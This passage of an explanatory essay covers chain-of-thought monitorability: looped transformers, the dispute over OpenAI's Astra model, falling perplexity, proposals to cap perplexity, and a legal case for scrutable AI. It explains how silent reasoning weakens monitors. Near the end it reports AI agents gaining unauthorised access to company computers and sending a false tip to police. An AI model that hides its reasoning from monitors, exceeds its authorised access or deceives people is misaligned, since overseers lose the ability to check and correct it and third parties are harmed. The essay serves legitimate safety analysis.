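| Ordinary, same size | 10 trillion | 10 | 10 trillion |
| Ordinary, same performance | 13.8 trillion | 13.8 | 13.8 trillion |
| Ordinary, same computing | 20 trillion | 20 | 20 trillion |

The looped model is clearly better than an unlooped model of the same size, but worse than one given the same compute. A developer could match it without looping by using 31% less compute and storing a model 38% larger. On these figures, the drawback of avoiding recurrent depth is the extra memory. That can still matter, because the largest models have to be spread over many chips, and moving parameters out of memory often slows them down.

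Newer looped designs may do better. According to the post's literature summary, which the AI model Claude Fable wrote at the author's request, researchers had long found that adding parameters works better than adding loops for the same amount of computing, but the makers of Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model released in July 2026, say they have overcome this. A commenter on the post reads the Loopie paper as showing that the model is about 30% faster than an unlooped model that does the same amount of work per word, because it uses memory better. Giving up a factor of 1.3 would amount to a delay of about three months if computing needs halve every 8 months. But the unlooped model in that comparison is just as deep, so its reasoning would be no easier to monitor.

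Adding passes doesn't seem to help for long. In small experiments by Saunshi and colleagues (2025), accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so going from six passes to twelve helps about as much as going from three to six. Other looped models, with 318 million parameters, got worse somewhere between three and six passes and collapsed at nine, although a stabilised version could train with twelve. Larger models have tended to use fewer passes. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32, while Ouro used four and Loopie uses two.

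These results suggest a small gain from a small number of loops. They don't cover the largest models or designs that pass a rich internal state from each word to the next, which could hide far more reasoning. Such designs have been slow to train because they must process a training text one word at a time, while a network can normally process all the words at once. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes its attempts one word at a time anyway. For this reason, the forum post's author has argued that recurrent designs become more practical as developers put more of their computing into reinforcement learning.

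### The 2025 appeal and the Astra dispute

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint appeal to preserve readable reasoning, which they described as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the signatories. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, and to evaluate it and report the results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the European Union's code of practice turns the request for evaluation and reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

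The appeal faced its first prominent test on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with expletives. Some researchers worried more about the precedent than the size of the step. According to Hashim, they think no company should take any step that might weaken monitorability, to set a norm against ever sacrificing it for performance.

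Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and could do little in a single pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still need to write down much of its reasoning. The forum poster guessed from this reply that Astra makes three or four passes.

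Greenblatt welcomed the figure but pointed out that it was consistent with OpenAI having chosen a low depth that it could easily increase. He wanted to know whether Astra would perform better with much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the new architecture made it natural to add far more depth in later models. The first possibility is realistic, since Huginn was trained mostly with far fewer than 64 passes but could still benefit from 64.

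Researchers also disagree about how much depth is safe. Fabien Roger had earlier proposed that an AI system still relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 operations bypasses readable words. He estimated that a single pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so his limit would allow 250 passes per word. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks limits of this kind are far too loose. He had asked experts in circuit complexity, which studies what calculations of limited depth can achieve, and they agreed that a limit has to be very low to rule out much.

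A factor of two could matter more than it appears to. The forum post cites a comparison of models with public weights, which found that increasing the number of layers 1.3 times doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. Doubling the number of layers would then lengthen those tasks about sixfold, because it equals about 2.6 successive increases of 1.3 times, and 2^2.6 is about 6. According to the post, the comparison had several confounding factors, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Even so, Pachocki's figure limits the number of steps, but the dispute is about what a model can accomplish in them.

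Astra's behaviour after its release on 3 September fits the concern. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that on coding tasks it used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor therefore had about a third as much text to read. Each token cost 2.5 times as much, so at maximum effort the total price was about the same, and Astra scored two points higher. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports a much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around logic puzzles, where Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. OpenAI changed more than the architecture between the two models, so nobody outside the company can say how much of either result comes from looping.

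OpenAI published the kind of report the 2025 paper had asked for. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Why better prediction means less writing

While defending Astra, Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons unrelated to architecture. The evidence came on 10 November, when Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI that included Pachocki, published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

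They measured monitorability indirectly, using two indicators. One was how capable a model is when it has to answer without any chain of thought. A model that can do a task this way doesn't need to write down its reasoning, so its text may reveal little even if it isn't hiding anything. They found that certain changes of architecture raise this ability, as does lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the network after it has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning.

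Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the log-perplexity is 0.69. Better predictions bring it down.

The link probably exists because a base model has to predict every token without writing out intermediate steps. Suppose a program in its training data multiplies 12 by 13 and the next line states the result. To give "156" a high probability, the network has to do the multiplication in a single pass. Training that improves such predictions therefore also trains the network to reason silently. Architecture can also help. If a question requires recalling one fact to find another, an ordinary network may have passed the layers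 that hold the second fact by the time it has retrieved the first. A looped network goes through those layers again, so it can then retrieve the second fact.

In its earlier work on the monitorability tax, OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Better base models need shorter chains, which tends to make their reasoning harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues consider their indicators imperfect, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

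Other groups have found the same trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, the length of task that models can do with written reasoning has grown about twice as fast, so written reasoning still adds a great deal. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were getting weaker in the UK institute's own tests of unreleased models.

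Perplexity has also begun to fall much faster. On 22 November OpenAI released figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.21 would take more than nine years at the first rate and about 16 months at the second. Some of the change could be an artefact, since the sample was small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens over the period.

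Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress then came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length, so much of it relied on reasoning written in readable text. If OpenAI's new perplexity figures are right, more of the progress since early 2026 has come from computation that the models don't write down.

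In a LessWrong post of 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) brings this evidence together and argues that lower perplexity consistently lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, and that architectural changes such as Astra's reported looping can add to the effect. The link is a correlation across models that also differ in size, data and date, so it is hard to isolate perplexity as the cause. In the same post, draganover calls on every frontier laboratory to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in its own models, as OpenAI has done.

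### Proposals to cap perplexity

OpenAI released its figures to support a proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects models to gain transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and current methods of checking their alignment to get worse. GPT-4o scored about 0.904. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, and a model in Pachocki's range would give it about 50%.

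Under such a cap, developers would forgo, or at least delay, some capability for the sake of legibility, because their means of reading what models do had not kept up. For the cap to work, laboratories must first be able to measure the same thing. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other uses 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.69, and it appears to have entered Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular problem.

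Anthropic's response raised deeper objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and agreed that laboratories need shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the post, they are that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains or tests a model, and that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern:

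| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 was well ahead of GPT-4.5, although ranking these models by perplexity would put GPT-4.5 first. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and they gained much of their advantage over GPT-4o by learning to work through problems in writing. For someone who wants legible agents, this is better than progress that needs no writing, so Kaplan's examples partly support a cap. That legibility could be lost, because Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains.

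A cap would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability has risen about half as fast among open reasoning models with equal perplexity as among the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. It would also not prevent the kind of change that caused the Astra dispute. If a new architecture can raise silent reasoning beyond what perplexity predicts, a model could stay under the cap and still need to write less. Protecting monitoring would therefore also require limiting opaque serial depth or directly measuring what models can do without writing.

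Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry that developers could game such a limit. In their most extreme example, a developer trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any cap. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but subtler ones would take technical skill to find. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so a company that broke the agreement or stole the methods could advance very quickly. They still favour the proposal, mainly because it would gain time and could be improved later.

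### The legal case for scrutable AI

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Proposals for a cap weigh monitorability against capability, a trade-off that O'Keefe and Winter reject. They wrote after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers at the AI company Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. They also describe an incident in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

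The police tip shows why readable reasoning matters to investigators. The agent might have believed the tip, mistaken the police department for part of a test, or known the tip was false and sent it anyway. The message would look the same in each case, but each would need a different fix, and the law often treats a mistake differently from a deliberate falsehood. If an agent reasoned without writing anything down, investigators would have only the message and whatever they could infer from its other actions.

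Taken literally, O'Keefe and Winter's principle would rule out much more than recurrent depth. Every improvement in a base model's predictions seems to let it do a little more without writing out its reasoning, so a developer could comply only by limiting ordinary training progress or by finding another way to examine the reasoning that no longer appears in the text.
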